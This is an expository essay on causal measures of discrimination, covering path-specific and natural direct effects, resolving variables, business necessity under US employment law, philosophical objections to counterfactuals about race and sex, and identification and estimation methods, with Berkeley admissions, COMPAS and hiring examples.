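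A resolving variable, such as a conviction record, may itself carry earlier discrimination. In their analysis of reoffending in Broward County, Nabi and Shpitser assume "for illustration" that using prior convictions is fair. Plečko and Bareinboim warn that race may affect the offence counts through biased policing. Suppose the police stop members of one group more often, so people who behave identically end up with different records. A predictor that uses only the record has an NDE of zero, because the NDE here counts only effects that bypass the record, but it still passes on the full effect of the policing.

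A path through a resolving variable has at least two arrows, and each needs its own justification. We have to ask whether the attribute's influence on the variable is acceptable (A → R) and whether the variable is relevant to the decision (R → Ŷ). The accountant's fitness test fails because it is irrelevant, while a conviction record may be relevant and still fail because of how people acquired it. Kilbertus and colleagues' definition, read literally, concerns only A → R, but people who defend a job requirement usually talk about relevance. It seems safest to require both. If analysts could measure conduct separately from convictions, they could make conduct the resolving variable and treat the record as an unresolved feature.

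The final premise can also classify too much as discrimination. Sex may affect which sports applicants mention on a CV, and a predictor may give those sports a tiny weight for no particular reason. On the skeptic viewpoint this is discrimination, only because nobody has approved the path. The premise is more plausible as a rule that puts the burden of proof on whoever chose the feature to justify using it, which seems reasonable to ask of an employer.

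### Business necessity

A defender of the method can reply that choosing R is an ethical and legal judgement that no statistical technique could make, and that a causal model at least forces people to write it down. People who disagree about a fairness score can then see whether they disagree about the causal graph or about what an employer may consider. Kilbertus's thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), describes decisions about which variables to mark as proxies or resolving variables as "deliberate judgment calls" that depend on the context.

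US employment law requires a similar judgement. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), black employees challenged a company that required a high school diploma or a pass in intelligence tests for jobs at its plant. The requirements were not intended to measure the ability to do any particular job. FindLaw credits the ruling with establishing disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

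*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) sets out the three steps of such a case:

1. The plaintiff shows that the practice leads to systematically different outcomes for a protected group.
2. The employer can defend the practice as a business necessity. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) opinion gives the wording of the defence, that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
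3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's purpose with less disparate impact.

Choosing resolving variables resembles the second step. Yu and colleagues make this connection explicitly in their audit of résumé screening, where they divide the mediators into a business-necessity part and a "redlining" part. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) lets developers keep selected paths as business-necessity exceptions while removing an attribute's other effects on a language model's output.

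The NDE has no counterpart to the third step of the legal analysis. Suppose a construction agency could replace its strength test with one that predicts performance equally well but has a smaller gap between men and women. A plaintiff could use the new test to defeat the agency's defence, but its existence would not change the NDE that bypasses the old test. An auditor who wants to follow the legal analysis therefore has to look for alternatives separately.

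Lawyers also disagree about what counts as necessary. According to *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), one side of a longstanding debate would accept any policy that increases profits, while the other points out that a competitive firm can often absorb a modest cost. The government's position can change too. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that, according to Morenoff (2026), finds that the established reading of Title VII exceeds federal power under the Constitution. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that under the opinion an employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Background checks and aptitude tests would be presumed job-related.

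An opinion of this kind does not bind the courts, and Law360's *Employment Authority* reported in October that a case about disparate-impact liability was heading to the Supreme Court. Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission revoked its guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records the same month. In the executive branch's view, the legal case for treating a conviction record as a resolving variable is therefore stronger than before, although this change did not come from any new evidence about how people acquire records.

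The choice can make a large practical difference. Plečko and Bareinboim built predictors from the Broward County data under four definitions of business necessity, which covered age and sex, the offence variables, both, or neither. The gap between racial groups' predictions was smallest when the definition covered neither set and largest when it covered both, while accuracy improved as it covered more. Including age and sex made little difference, so most of the change came from the offence variables, which are also the ones that biased policing could affect. Anyone who reports an NDE should therefore name the variables in R and justify including them. If the case for one of them is weak, also reporting the effect without it would help.

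### Fairness to one person

All the path-specific effects above are averages, but a rejected applicant may care more about their own case. Under Chiappa's path-specific counterfactual fairness, a decision is fair towards an individual if it would have been the same had the protected attribute been different along the unfair paths. For a woman applying to Berkeley, this means that the college would have made the same decision if it had treated her as a man along A → Y while her department stayed the same. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that this criterion reduces to counterfactual fairness if all causal paths are unfair.

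In the linear model, the individual and average effects are the same. The background terms cancel when we subtract Ŷ(0) from Ŷ(1, R(0)), so the effect is w_A + w_X·α for every person. If the average effect is zero, so is everyone's effect. In other models, the average effect can be zero even when individual effects are not. Suppose an agency has two recruiters who each see half the applicants. One raises women's chances by 10 percentage points, and the other lowers them by 10. The average effect of sex is zero, but no woman who applies gets the same chance as an equally qualified man.

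Chikahara and colleagues make this objection to Nabi and Shpitser's method, which limits only the average over the population. They take a stricter condition from earlier work, which requires the average unfair effect to be zero among people with the same values for all features. If the recruiter is one of the features, the agency fails this test. But people with identical features can differ in their background terms, so effects can still cancel among them.

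For example, suppose that the agency hires half of a group of applicants with identical features, and that it would still hire half of them if we switched sex along the unfair paths. The average effect is zero whether the agency would hire the same people or exactly those it now rejects. Chikahara and colleagues define the probability of individual unfairness as the chance that the decision about a person would change, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

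We cannot distinguish these possibilities from hiring records, which contain only one decision for each applicant. To work out the other decision, we need to know how that applicant's features would have responded to the change. Chiappa's method estimates this from a fitted causal model and corrects each person's features, instead of constraining an average. In the linear version, each feature is the sum of its causes' contributions and a background term. We can subtract the known contributions to recover the background term, then recompute the feature without the unfair influence.

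Chikahara and colleagues object that this kind of calculation depends on the form of the equations. In one of their examples, the number of children is A + U·Q, where Q is the applicant's qualifications and U is a background term. Because U is multiplied by Q instead of added, a model that assumes addition gets the individual counterfactuals wrong. To avoid this assumption, they penalize an upper bound on the probability of individual unfairness, which they can estimate from the two average hiring rates.

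## What it means to change race or sex and hold other things fixed

Every effect defined so far relies on giving the same person another value of A. It is clear what that involves if A is a drug, but much less clear if A is race or sex. The law professor and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu argue that comparing the same person under different values of race or sex rests on a mistake about what race and sex are.

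### The objection

In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up, goes out in New York and gets a free newspaper and a $50,000 bank loan without collateral. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that it makes no sense to imagine Murphy as white and otherwise the same, because living as a black man has shaped nearly everything else about him, including his education, speech and humour. Some people object to treating race as a cause because nobody can change an applicant's race before an interview. Her argument does not rely on this objection, since we can reason about changes that nobody could make.

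A causal graph could accommodate this by giving race many effects. But Kohler-Hausmann also holds that race consists of social meanings and practices, and that skin colour and names are only signs of it. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) use this view to object to the graphs themselves. They distinguish causing something from constituting it. A thrown rock causes a window to break, whereas two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom constitute a water molecule. Removing a hydrogen atom doesn't show us how water behaves without it, because what remains is not water. Similarly, they suggest, Sunday Mass may be part of what Catholicism is rather than an effect of it. In the Berkeley case, they regard the association between men and mathematics as part of what sex means in our society, but the graph shows department choice as a separate effect of sex.

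Applied to the NDE, the argument is:

1. The NDE has a definite value only if A can change while the variables in R stay as they are.
2. Race and sex consist partly of social facts, including some that the graph shows as effects of A, such as education or choice of department.
3. If one thing partly constitutes another, the two cannot vary separately.
4. So if R contains such facts, the NDE of race or sex has no definite value.

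Limiting the effect to chosen paths doesn't settle what it means to change race, because a path-specific effect also starts by changing race at the top of the diagram (essay in Phenomenal World, 2019).

People disagree about how much of race is social in this sense. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "thin" theories, on which a person's race depends only on appearance and ancestry, from "thick" theories, on which it also depends on facts such as employment and housing. On a thin theory, education is not part of race, so the argument fails for any R that contains only education.

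Even on a thick theory, the claim that the two cannot vary separately is doubtful for individuals. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a particular Catholic may skip Mass, and that we can easily describe such a person to a decision-maker. They argue that if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would mean something else. But for the NDE we can change one applicant at a time, leave the rest of society as it is, and average the results. They would reply that individual cases matter only as evidence about the categories in general. That seems too strong for an audit of one employer, where the complaint is about how the employer treated particular people. Their objection is stronger against using an NDE to predict what would happen in a society where men and women chose the same subjects.

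Even for one person, there may be several candidates for "the same person with a different sex", and we cannot use the data to choose between them. The *Bostock* case included a man whose employer fired him for being attracted to men. If we change his sex and keep his attraction to men, we get a straight woman, who would have kept her job. If we instead keep his attraction to his own sex, we get a lesbian, who would have been fired. The majority made the first comparison and the dissenters the second. In a similar example from Kohler-Hausmann, a man and a woman apply for jobs with identical résumés and identical skirts, but an employer will not see the skirts in the same way.

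Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also argue that an effect alone cannot explain why discrimination is wrong. Suppose an admissions officer rejects everyone with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The arrow from earlobes to admission looks just like the arrow from sex to admission, but earlobes do not affect people's standing in society. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, grants that we cannot use causal tests to decide which categories deserve protection, but argues that we still need them to find out whether somebody acted on a protected category. This seems right, and we have to choose the protected attribute before we can calculate the NDE.

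### Changing what the employer sees

James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers study perceived race instead of race itself. Changing perceived race means changing a decision-maker's belief about an applicant's race, so everything already on the applicant's record can stay the same.

Experimenters can make this change. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, such as Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Weinberger explains that the researchers chose the names using birth certificates and a survey. They left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American but which survey respondents did not perceive as such.

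This kind of experiment measures a controlled direct effect of the name, averaged over the résumés sent. It equals the NDE of race bypassing everything else on the résumé if

- employers learn an applicant's race only from the name
- the name affects them only by indicating race
- the résumés have the same mix of contents as those of the baseline group.

When the penalty varies with qualifications, the average effect depends on how many people have each qualification. The employer described earlier who penalises only qualified members of group 1 has an NDE of −0.08, because 80% of group 0 has the qualification. If only half the résumés in a study showed the qualification, the estimated effect would be 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−0.10) = −0.05.

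Swapping names also holds the unresolved features X fixed along with R, so it would miss the whole 6-point penalty for women in the score that rewarded long unbroken employment. The experiment does not measure any earlier discrimination that shaped the résumé either. Kohler-Hausmann quotes Greiner and Rubin as acknowledging that much depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events".

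Weinberger objects to replacing race with perceived race in the graph, because this employer's perception cannot explain how the applicant got their qualifications. He keeps race as the cause and treats the name as a signal of it. The experimenter gives the signal the value it would have had if the applicant's race were different, and so measures the effect of race along one path. He compares this to testing whether authenticity affects a painting's price by changing the label, which a dealer can do even though nobody can turn a forgery into an original. Mossé and colleagues reply that, to avoid the original objection, he would have to treat schools, neighbourhoods and social position as signals too, which would leave only a thin theory of race.

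Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that perceiving someone's race changes how a decision-maker understands the rest of the file. Suppose a prosecutor reads that a black arrestee and a white arrestee both have no prior arrests. If the prosecutor believes that black people face a higher risk of arrest, a clean record is more surprising for the black arrestee, so the prosecutor learns different things from identical records. Whether the prosecutor should still treat the two arrestees alike is a moral question, and researchers who hold the number of arrests fixed have already assumed an answer.

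This is a good objection to describing the result as the effect of "race alone", but it does not make the result undefined. If an employer trusts a diploma less when the name on it sounds black, the measured effect of swapping names includes that distrust. The NDE also includes it, as an interaction between A and R. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that such studies can provide evidence of discrimination. She thinks they do so because most people agree that applicants with these credentials deserve equal treatment, not because the experimenters have isolated race.

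### Splitting the attribute into components

In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) avoid nested counterfactuals by dividing the cause into parts. Their example is again giving up smoking, where A is smoking, M is high blood pressure and Y is a heart attack. They split A into N, exposure to nicotine, and O, exposure to everything else in a cigarette. In the existing data, N and O always equal A, because smokers get both and people who have stopped get neither.

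Suppose nicotine affects heart attacks only through blood pressure, and the other substances do not affect blood pressure. If everyone then switched to nicotine-free cigarettes:

1. N would be 0, so blood pressure would be M(0), as if they had stopped smoking.
2. O would be 1, so the other substances would affect the heart as they do in ordinary smokers.
3. The outcome would therefore be Y(1, M(0)), the nested counterfactual.

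It follows that

NDE = mean of Y(N = 0, O = 1) − mean of Y(N = 0, O = 0)

Both terms describe something an experimenter could do. A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes could also reveal an error in an earlier estimate that relied on cross-world independence, an assumption that no experiment on A and M alone can test.

Robins and colleagues cite the *Carson* sentence as another use of the effect. For hiring, the obvious split is between race as the employer sees it (O) and race as it has shaped the applicant's life (N). Changing only O is a name swap, and it gives the NDE that bypasses R if N affects the decision only through R. If N also affects the decision through unresolved features, such as an address or a gap in employment, we have to split N again, into one component that shapes those features and another that shapes R. It is hard to say what either component would be in a person's life,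 and Robins and colleagues require components to have a real meaning rather than be copies of A under new names. For race, then, this reply makes clear what a name swap measures, but it does not obviously extend to the rest of the NDE.

Kohler-Hausmann would probably object to the split itself. She criticises a related proposal by Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, who treat race as a "bundle of sticks" that researchers can manipulate one at a time. If the effects of race depend on how the sticks fit together, changing one may alter what the others do.

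### Sending noise along an arrow

Another approach leaves people's race unchanged and changes who knows it. Weinberger discusses a 2006 study by Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway, who compared traffic stops by day and by night on the assumption that police officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. Díaz (2023), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, develops a general method from a similar idea, modeled partly on résumé experiments. He leaves A as it is but replaces the value passed along chosen arrows with a random draw from the distribution of A among people with the same baseline covariates. He calls the resulting change in the relationship between A and Y a causal influence, to distinguish it from a causal effect.

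We can apply this to the arrow A → Y for the employer who penalises only qualified members of group 1. Suppose the groups are the same size. The employer hires 52% of group 0 and 35% of group 1, a gap of −0.17. If a coin toss replaced the information about each applicant's group, the employer would hire qualified people at an average rate of 0.55 and unqualified people at 0.2, whatever their actual group:

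- group 0: 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.48
- group 1: 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.375

The gap would shrink to −0.105, so the influence along the direct arrow, measured as a change in the gap, is −0.17 − (−0.105) = −0.065. This falls between the NDE from 0 to 1, which is −0.08, and its counterpart from 1 to 0, which corresponds to a penalty of 0.05. The influence also depends on the sizes of the groups. If only a tenth of applicants belonged to group 1, the influence would be −0.053, while the NDE would stay the same. The influence and the NDE agree for the original employer, whose penalty is the same for everyone, but in general they differ.

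Díaz presents these measures as descriptions of causal relations, not as guides to what an action would achieve. They do not require us to imagine an applicant of another race, but they still need a graph with separate arrows from race to education and from race to the decision. If education is part of race, the first arrow is a mistake, and adding noise to the second does not correct it.

### Race as a coarser description

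Mossé and colleagues instead accept that education may be part of race and put the two in separate models. They use the analogy of a bird trained to peck at anything red. An object's colour cannot change from red to blue without its shade changing, for example from crimson to cyan, so colour and shade do not belong in the same causal model. We can still say that redness makes the bird peck. On this view, race is a coarser description of many facts about a person, and changing a person's race means changing enough of those facts.

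This is straightforward if every way of making the change has the same effect, as it does for the bird. But different ways of changing race may have different effects. For example, replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically black university, might affect callbacks differently from replacing Greg with Jamal. Mossé and colleagues accept that someone has to decide how to combine such effects, and that the decision is partly moral.

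The NDE raises a further difficulty if education is both a resolving variable and part of race, because we can then hold education fixed only by changing other parts of race, such as name or appearance. The resulting effect is well defined, but it is the effect of one way of changing race, and an auditor would have to specify which.

### Changing the input to a predictor

Part of this dispute disappears when the decision-maker is a predictor. If race or sex is one of its input fields, an auditor can change that field, keep the other inputs the same and run the predictor again. The result has a definite meaning under any theory of race or sex, because it depends only on what the predictor computes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves explain direct effects on admission by imagining a change to the sex reported on the application form. If the input is a résumé, the auditor can swap the name,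 as researchers do in audits of language models.

In the linear model, we can find w_A by changing the sex field and w_X by changing the length of employment. But the NDE bypassing R also depends on α, the effect of being a woman on length of employment, and α depends on what we mean by the career this woman would have had as a man.

An auditor can measure the direct effect without imagining anyone's life with a different race or sex by looking only at people whose actual value of A is 0 and holding their other inputs fixed. Their features already have their baseline values, so changing the A field to 1 produces the nested counterfactual directly. For people in group 1, the same counterfactual would require the features they would have had in group 0. The resulting direct effect therefore applies only to group 0, and it excludes any influence of A through the other inputs.

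## When the effect can be computed from data

An auditor can rerun a predictor, but not a human employer's decisions or an applicant's upbringing. The auditor has only records of those, and no record contains anyone's Y(1, R(0)). An effect is identified if we can compute it from the distribution of the observed data, given our causal assumptions. Identifying the NDE requires five assumptions.

### Five assumptions

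Nabi and Shpitser state four of them, and the fifth is overlap. For the NDE bypassing R, with baseline covariates C, they are:

- Consistency. Setting a variable to a value has the same result as the variable taking that value by itself. This fails if some people earn the qualification in three years and others in a weekend, and the employer can tell, because "hired with the qualification" then describes two different outcomes.
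- No hidden confounding of the attribute. Among people with the same C, nothing unmeasured links A to R or to Y. This fails for the employer who turned away people with convictions if the records leave out gender.
- No hidden confounding of R and the outcome. This fails if ability, which is not in the records, helps people both to get the qualification and to do well at interview.
- Overlap. Each group must include people with every value of C, and any value of R found in group 0 must also occur in group 1 at the same C. If nobody in group 1 has the qualification, the records cannot show how the employer would treat someone in group 1 who did.
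- Cross-world independence. Given C, the outcome a person would have in group 1 with R set to r is independent of the R they would have had in group 0. This fails if persistence decides who gets the qualification in group 0 and who impresses the employer in group 1, even if it does only one of these things in each group.

### The mediation formula

With these assumptions, we can replace the nested counterfactual with quantities from the records. Among people with C = c, the mean of Y(1, R(0)) equals each of the following:

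1. Σ_r E[Y(1, r) | R(0) = r, c] × P(R(0) = r | c). This only splits people up by their value of R(0).
2. Σ_r E[Y(1, r) | c] × P(R(0) = r | c). Cross-world independence lets us drop the condition R(0) = r.
3. Σ_r E[Y(1, r) | A = 1, R = r, c] × P(R(0) = r | A = 0, c). Without hidden confounding, people who actually have these values of A and R are representative of everyone with the same C.
4. Σ_r E[Y | A = 1, R = r, c] × P(R = r | A = 0, c). By consistency, their potential outcomes are the ones in the records.

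Overlap ensures that the averages in the last two lines exist. Averaging over C and subtracting the mean of Y(0) gives Pearl's mediation formula:

NDE = Σ_c Σ_r (E[Y | A = 1, r, c] − E[Y | A = 0, r, c]) × P(r | A = 0, c) × P(c)

In the hiring example, which has no covariates, this is 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.2) + 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.10, as before.

### Why no experiment can check cross-world independence

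Robins and colleagues describe a trial that could check for ordinary confounding by setting both A and R at random. If people assigned to A = 1 and R = r have different outcomes from people who were assigned only A = 1 and whose R turned out to be r, something unmeasured affects both R and Y. But to observe a person's Y(1, R(0)), the experimenter would have to set A to 0, note R, and then start again with the same person and A set to 1, which is occasionally possible when A is a drug but not when it is an upbringing.

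Robins and colleagues use an invented study of river blindness to show what can go wrong. A is whether a person belongs to a drug trial, R is whether they take the drug ivermectin, and Y is whether their sight deteriorates. Outside the trial, people who readily accept treatment are more likely to take the drug. Inside the trial, the drug is assigned at random, but the same people are more likely to accept treatment at a clinic for its side effects. Willingness to accept treatment therefore affects R outside the trial and Y inside it, but never both in the same setting. An experiment on A and R would show no confounding, yet the mediation formula would still give the wrong answer.

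Without this assumption, the data may not determine even the sign of the NDE. For yes-or-no variables, Robins and colleagues give the exact range of values the NDE could then take. In the hiring example, 80% of applicants would be qualified in group 0, and 50% would get an offer in group 1 if they were qualified. Nobody can observe how much these two sets of applicants overlap, but between 30% and 50% of all applicants must be in both. Similarly, 20% would be unqualified in group 0 and 10% would get an offer in group 1 if they were unqualified, so between 0% and 10% are in both. The mean of Y(1, R(0)) is therefore between 0.30 and 0.60, and the NDE is between −0.22 and +0.08.

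*Non-parametric efficient causal mediation with intermediate confounders* (2019) concludes that experiments cannot falsify claims about natural effects. It also notes that the mediation formula still gives the weighted average of controlled direct effects described earlier, even without cross-world independence. Its alternative, the interventional direct effect, gives each person a value of R drawn at random from people at the baseline with the same covariates, instead of their own R(0). Either description seems good enough for auditing an employer. An auditor who doubts cross-world independence can report −0.10 as the average penalty at group 0's mix of qualifications, without claiming to know what would have happened to each applicant.

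### Hidden common causes

Hidden confounding of R and the outcome is harder to correct for. Suppose half the applicants in each group are able, but the records do not show which ones. In group 0, all the able applicants and half of the others get the qualification, while in group 1 only the able applicants do. The employer hires 60% of able applicants and 20% of the rest based on an interview, ignoring both group and qualification, so the true NDE is zero.

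All qualified applicants in group 1 are able, compared with two-thirds of those in group 0. The employer therefore hires 60% of qualified applicants from group 1 and 46.7% from group 0, and 20% of unqualified applicants from either group. The mediation formula gives 0.75 × (0.60 − 0.467) + 0.25 × 0 = 0.10, an apparent advantage for group 1.

Now suppose the employer also lowers the hiring chance of everyone in group 1 by 10 percentage points. The formula gives 0.75 × (0.50 − 0.467) + 0.25 × (0.10 − 0.20) = 0. It misses the whole penalty and attributes the gap in hiring to a qualification that the employer never looks at.

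*Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (Shpitser, 2012) explains this kind of error using a hallway light with a switch at each end. If Alice sees the light come on and has not touched her switch, she can infer that Uma used the other one. Similarly, if someone from group 1 has the qualification, being in group 0 cannot explain it, so ability is the more likely explanation. Assigning A at random would not remove the error, because it comes from comparing people with the same R.

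### The recanting witness

Even if we measure every common cause, the NDE may not be identified. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl described the problem in 2005. Let L be the side of town where an applicant lives, and R the side where they trained. Half of each group lives on each side, and nine in ten people train on the side where they live. The employer hires everyone in group 0, but rejects members of group 1 who trained on the side where they don't live.

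If R is the resolving variable and L is not, the nested counterfactual is Y(1, L(1), R(0, L(0))). Here the decision depends directly on the address L that each person would have in group 1, but where they trained depends on the address they would have in group 0. L is therefore a recanting witness, as the number of children was when the strength test was the resolving variable.

If being in group 1 changes nobody's address, a tenth of people would have a home and a training place on different sides, and the NDE is −0.1. If it instead moves everyone to the opposite side, half of each group still lives on each side, but nine-tenths of people would have a mismatch, and the NDE is −0.9. The two cases produce identical data, even in any experiment that sets A, L and R.

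This is also a failure of cross-world independence. *Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators under Unmeasured Mediator-Outcome Confounding* (2022) states that, in structural causal models with independent background terms, the assumptions about R and the outcome hold jointly only if the attribute does not affect any common cause of the two.

Shpitser generalised the recanting witness to cover hidden common causes. A district is a set of variables that hidden common causes link, directly or in a chain, and a variable with no such links is a district by itself. As Robins and colleagues restate the result, a path-specific effect is not identified if it requires A to be 1 for one arrow into a district and 0 for another, or both for the same arrow. The address L is a district by itself, and the effect requires both values of A for it. In the ability example, R and Y form a district, and the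 effect requires A = 0 for R and A = 1 for Y.

### The edge g-formula

When no district has this problem and there are no hidden variables, the edge g-formula gives the path-specific effect. We multiply the distributions of each variable given its direct causes, using A = 1 where the arrow from A lies on a chosen path and A = 0 where it does not.

For the construction agency, M was the number of children, W the strength test, and every path was unfair except A → W → Y. The formula for the mean of Y(1, M(1), W(0, M(1))) is

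Σ_{c,m,w} E[Y | A = 1, m, w, c] × P(w | A = 0, m, c) × P(m | A = 1, c) × P(c)

Subtracting the mean of Y(0) gives the unfair effect, which is again −5.5 points with the coefficients used earlier.

This formula would still be correct if M and Y had a hidden common cause, such as ambition, because it sets A = 1 for both. But we could no longer identify the effect along A → Y alone, which requires A = 0 for M and A = 1 for Y. So the effect along several paths can be easier to identify than the effect along a single arrow. *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson, 2019) also shows that an effect can be identifiable for the whole population but not within levels of C. An auditor may therefore be able to estimate an overall direct effect but not separate effects for older and younger applicants.

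Some of these problems disappear for a predictor whose equation is known. If Ŷ depends only on A, R and C, then Ŷ(1, r) is the same for everyone with the same C, so among them it cannot be related to R(0). We also don't need members of group 1 with every value of R, since we can run the predictor on any combination of inputs. We still need the distribution of R at the baseline, so hidden confounding of A and R remains a problem. If the predictor also uses unresolved features X, the other problems return, because a hidden common cause of X and R can cause the same problem as a hidden common cause of Y and R, and a feature that affects R can be a recanting witness.

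### Three estimators

Real records often have so many covariates that few people share the same values, so analysts have to fit models to make estimates for combinations with little data. The outcome model predicts Y from A, R and C. The mediator model gives the probability of each value of R given A and C, and the attribute model gives the probability of belonging to each group given C. Nabi and Shpitser discuss three estimators of the NDE that use different combinations of these models.

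The plug-in estimator puts the outcome and mediator models into the mediation formula. Inverse-probability weighting does without an outcome model and instead reweights people in group 1 until their R's are distributed as in group 0. Each person in group 1 gets the weight

w = P(R | A = 0, C) / [P(A = 1 | C) × P(R | A = 1, C)]

In the hiring example, qualified people in group 1 get a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and unqualified people get a weight of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, up to a constant that depends on the group's size. The reweighted hiring rate is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.42, which is the mean of Y(1, R(0)).

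The triply robust estimator starts from the plug-in estimate and corrects it with the data. Let μ be the outcome model's prediction for a person's R and C with A = 1, and let η be the average of such predictions over the R's that the mediator model expects at A = 0. The estimate of the mean of Y(1, R(0)) is the sample average of

η + [A = 1] × w × (Y − μ) + [A = 0] × (μ − η) / P(A = 0 | C)

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The middle term uses outcomes in group 1 to correct the outcome model, and the last uses the actual R's in group 0 to correct the mediator model. We then subtract a similar estimate of the mean of Y(0). (Nabi and Shpitser's printed formula has a plus sign before its final term, which should be a minus.)

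| Estimator | Models that must be right | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | Outcome and mediator | Errors in the outcome model go straight into the estimate |
| Inverse-probability weighting | Mediator and attribute | A few people get very large weights if overlap is poor |
| Triply robust | Any two of the three | Requires fitting all three models, and also uses weights |

Nabi and Shpitser recommend the second or third estimator when developers tune the outcome model for predictive accuracy, since a model chosen for that purpose may not be the true one. This matters for their method, which uses the estimate as a constraint in training. But no estimator can correct a failure of identification. In the ability example, all three would approach the same wrong answer as the sample grew.

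### Deleting arrows

Nabi and Shpitser report that when an effect is unidentified, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017) cut paths from the attribute to the outcome until it becomes identified. Nabi and Shpitser object that this is "redefining success", because a repair that works in the altered model may not make anything fairer in the real world.

The town example supports them. Deleting the arrow from group to address gives an NDE of −0.1, while deleting the arrow from address to training place gives −0.5. The true value could be −0.9, and the data give us no reason to prefer one deletion over another.

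One defence of deleting arrows to get an answer is that every causal graph leaves out some weak influences, and a court or regulator may have to decide before better data exist. Nabi and Shpitser argue that in areas such as predicting reoffending, it is better to fail now and find a better method later than to make an improper correction that preserves discrimination. They seem right about any arrow the analyst believes is there. Needing an answer is not a good reason to delete an arrow, though outside evidence that the influence is negligible would be.

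They suggest three alternatives:

- Measure the hidden common cause, or a reliable proxy for it.
- Use a wider set of paths whose combined effect is identified. This limits the original effect only if the effects along the added paths have the same sign, since otherwise they can cancel it.
- Calculate bounds on the effect.

Other researchers replace the missing information with different assumptions. *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis with unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (Sun and Ye, 2020) identifies natural effects despite a hidden common cause of mediator and outcome, by restricting how the spread of the data varies. In *Identifying and Estimating Causal Direct Effects Under Unmeasured Confounding*, Boileau, Hejazi and colleagues (2026) allow hidden confounding of the exposure and the mediator, and relax cross-world independence. They apply their method to a vaccine study,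 where researchers know a good deal about how the exposure works. It is not obvious that anyone could defend similar conditions for race.

### Bounds and the COMPAS score

Bounds can also show how much hidden confounding it would take to change a conclusion. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2016) gives bounds on the direct and indirect effects without assuming a particular form for the confounding. *Improved sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator–outcome confounding* (Sjölander and Waernbaum, 2024) also derives conditions that a hidden common cause must meet to explain away an observed effect entirely. *Causal fairness under unobserved confounding* (2023) derives bounds for measures of fairness. Its example is predicting prison sentences when the data omit a defendant's housing and family background.

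In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) applied this approach to COMPAS, the commercial risk score used in Broward County. They reduced each variable to two values, so the attribute is being over 30 rather than under 30, and the outcome is a score above 5 out of 10. They used an algorithm to infer possible causal graphs from the data, narrowed them down with background knowledge, and allowed for hidden common causes. Then they drew 4,000 models that fitted the data and calculated the effect in each.

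For the direct effect of age, 95% of the results were between −0.004 and 0.098. So moving from under 30 to over 30, with the charge and prior record unchanged, would change the chance of a high score by between −0.4 and +9.8 percentage points. The negative direct effect of age reported in the paper's abstract is a different quantity, which conditions on a person's actual age group and has an interval from −0.235 to 0.001. Both could be right, because the overall effect averages over the two age groups, but quoting either one without saying which would be ambiguous.

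These intervals are also not worst-case bounds. They leave out the most extreme 5% of the sampled models, and where the data don't constrain the models, the sampling depends on the prior probabilities that Rho and colleagues chose. Their choice of graph matters even more. It has no causal path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects of race were zero before the sampling began, and a gap of 23 to 28 points counted as entirely spurious. Anyone who thinks that race affects arrests and convictions would reject that graph and the zero effects that follow from it.

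### Testing the Berkeley data

The earlier Berkeley model had no hidden common causes. The statistician William Kruskal objected to this assumption in an exchange published in 1977, because an applicant's state of residence, for example, might affect both the choice of department and the decision. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) tested whether one could still detect a direct effect of sex from the data if such causes exist.

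Their test uses an inequality that Pearl derived in 1995. If sex has no direct effect, a given department d would make the same decision about an applicant whether they were a man or a woman. The share of either sex who apply to d and get in cannot exceed the share of all applicants whom d would admit. The share who apply to d and are turned down cannot exceed the share whom d would reject. Since the shares that d would admit and reject add up to 1,

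max_a P(M = d, Y = 1 | A = a) + max_a P(M = d, Y = 0 | A = a) ≤ 1

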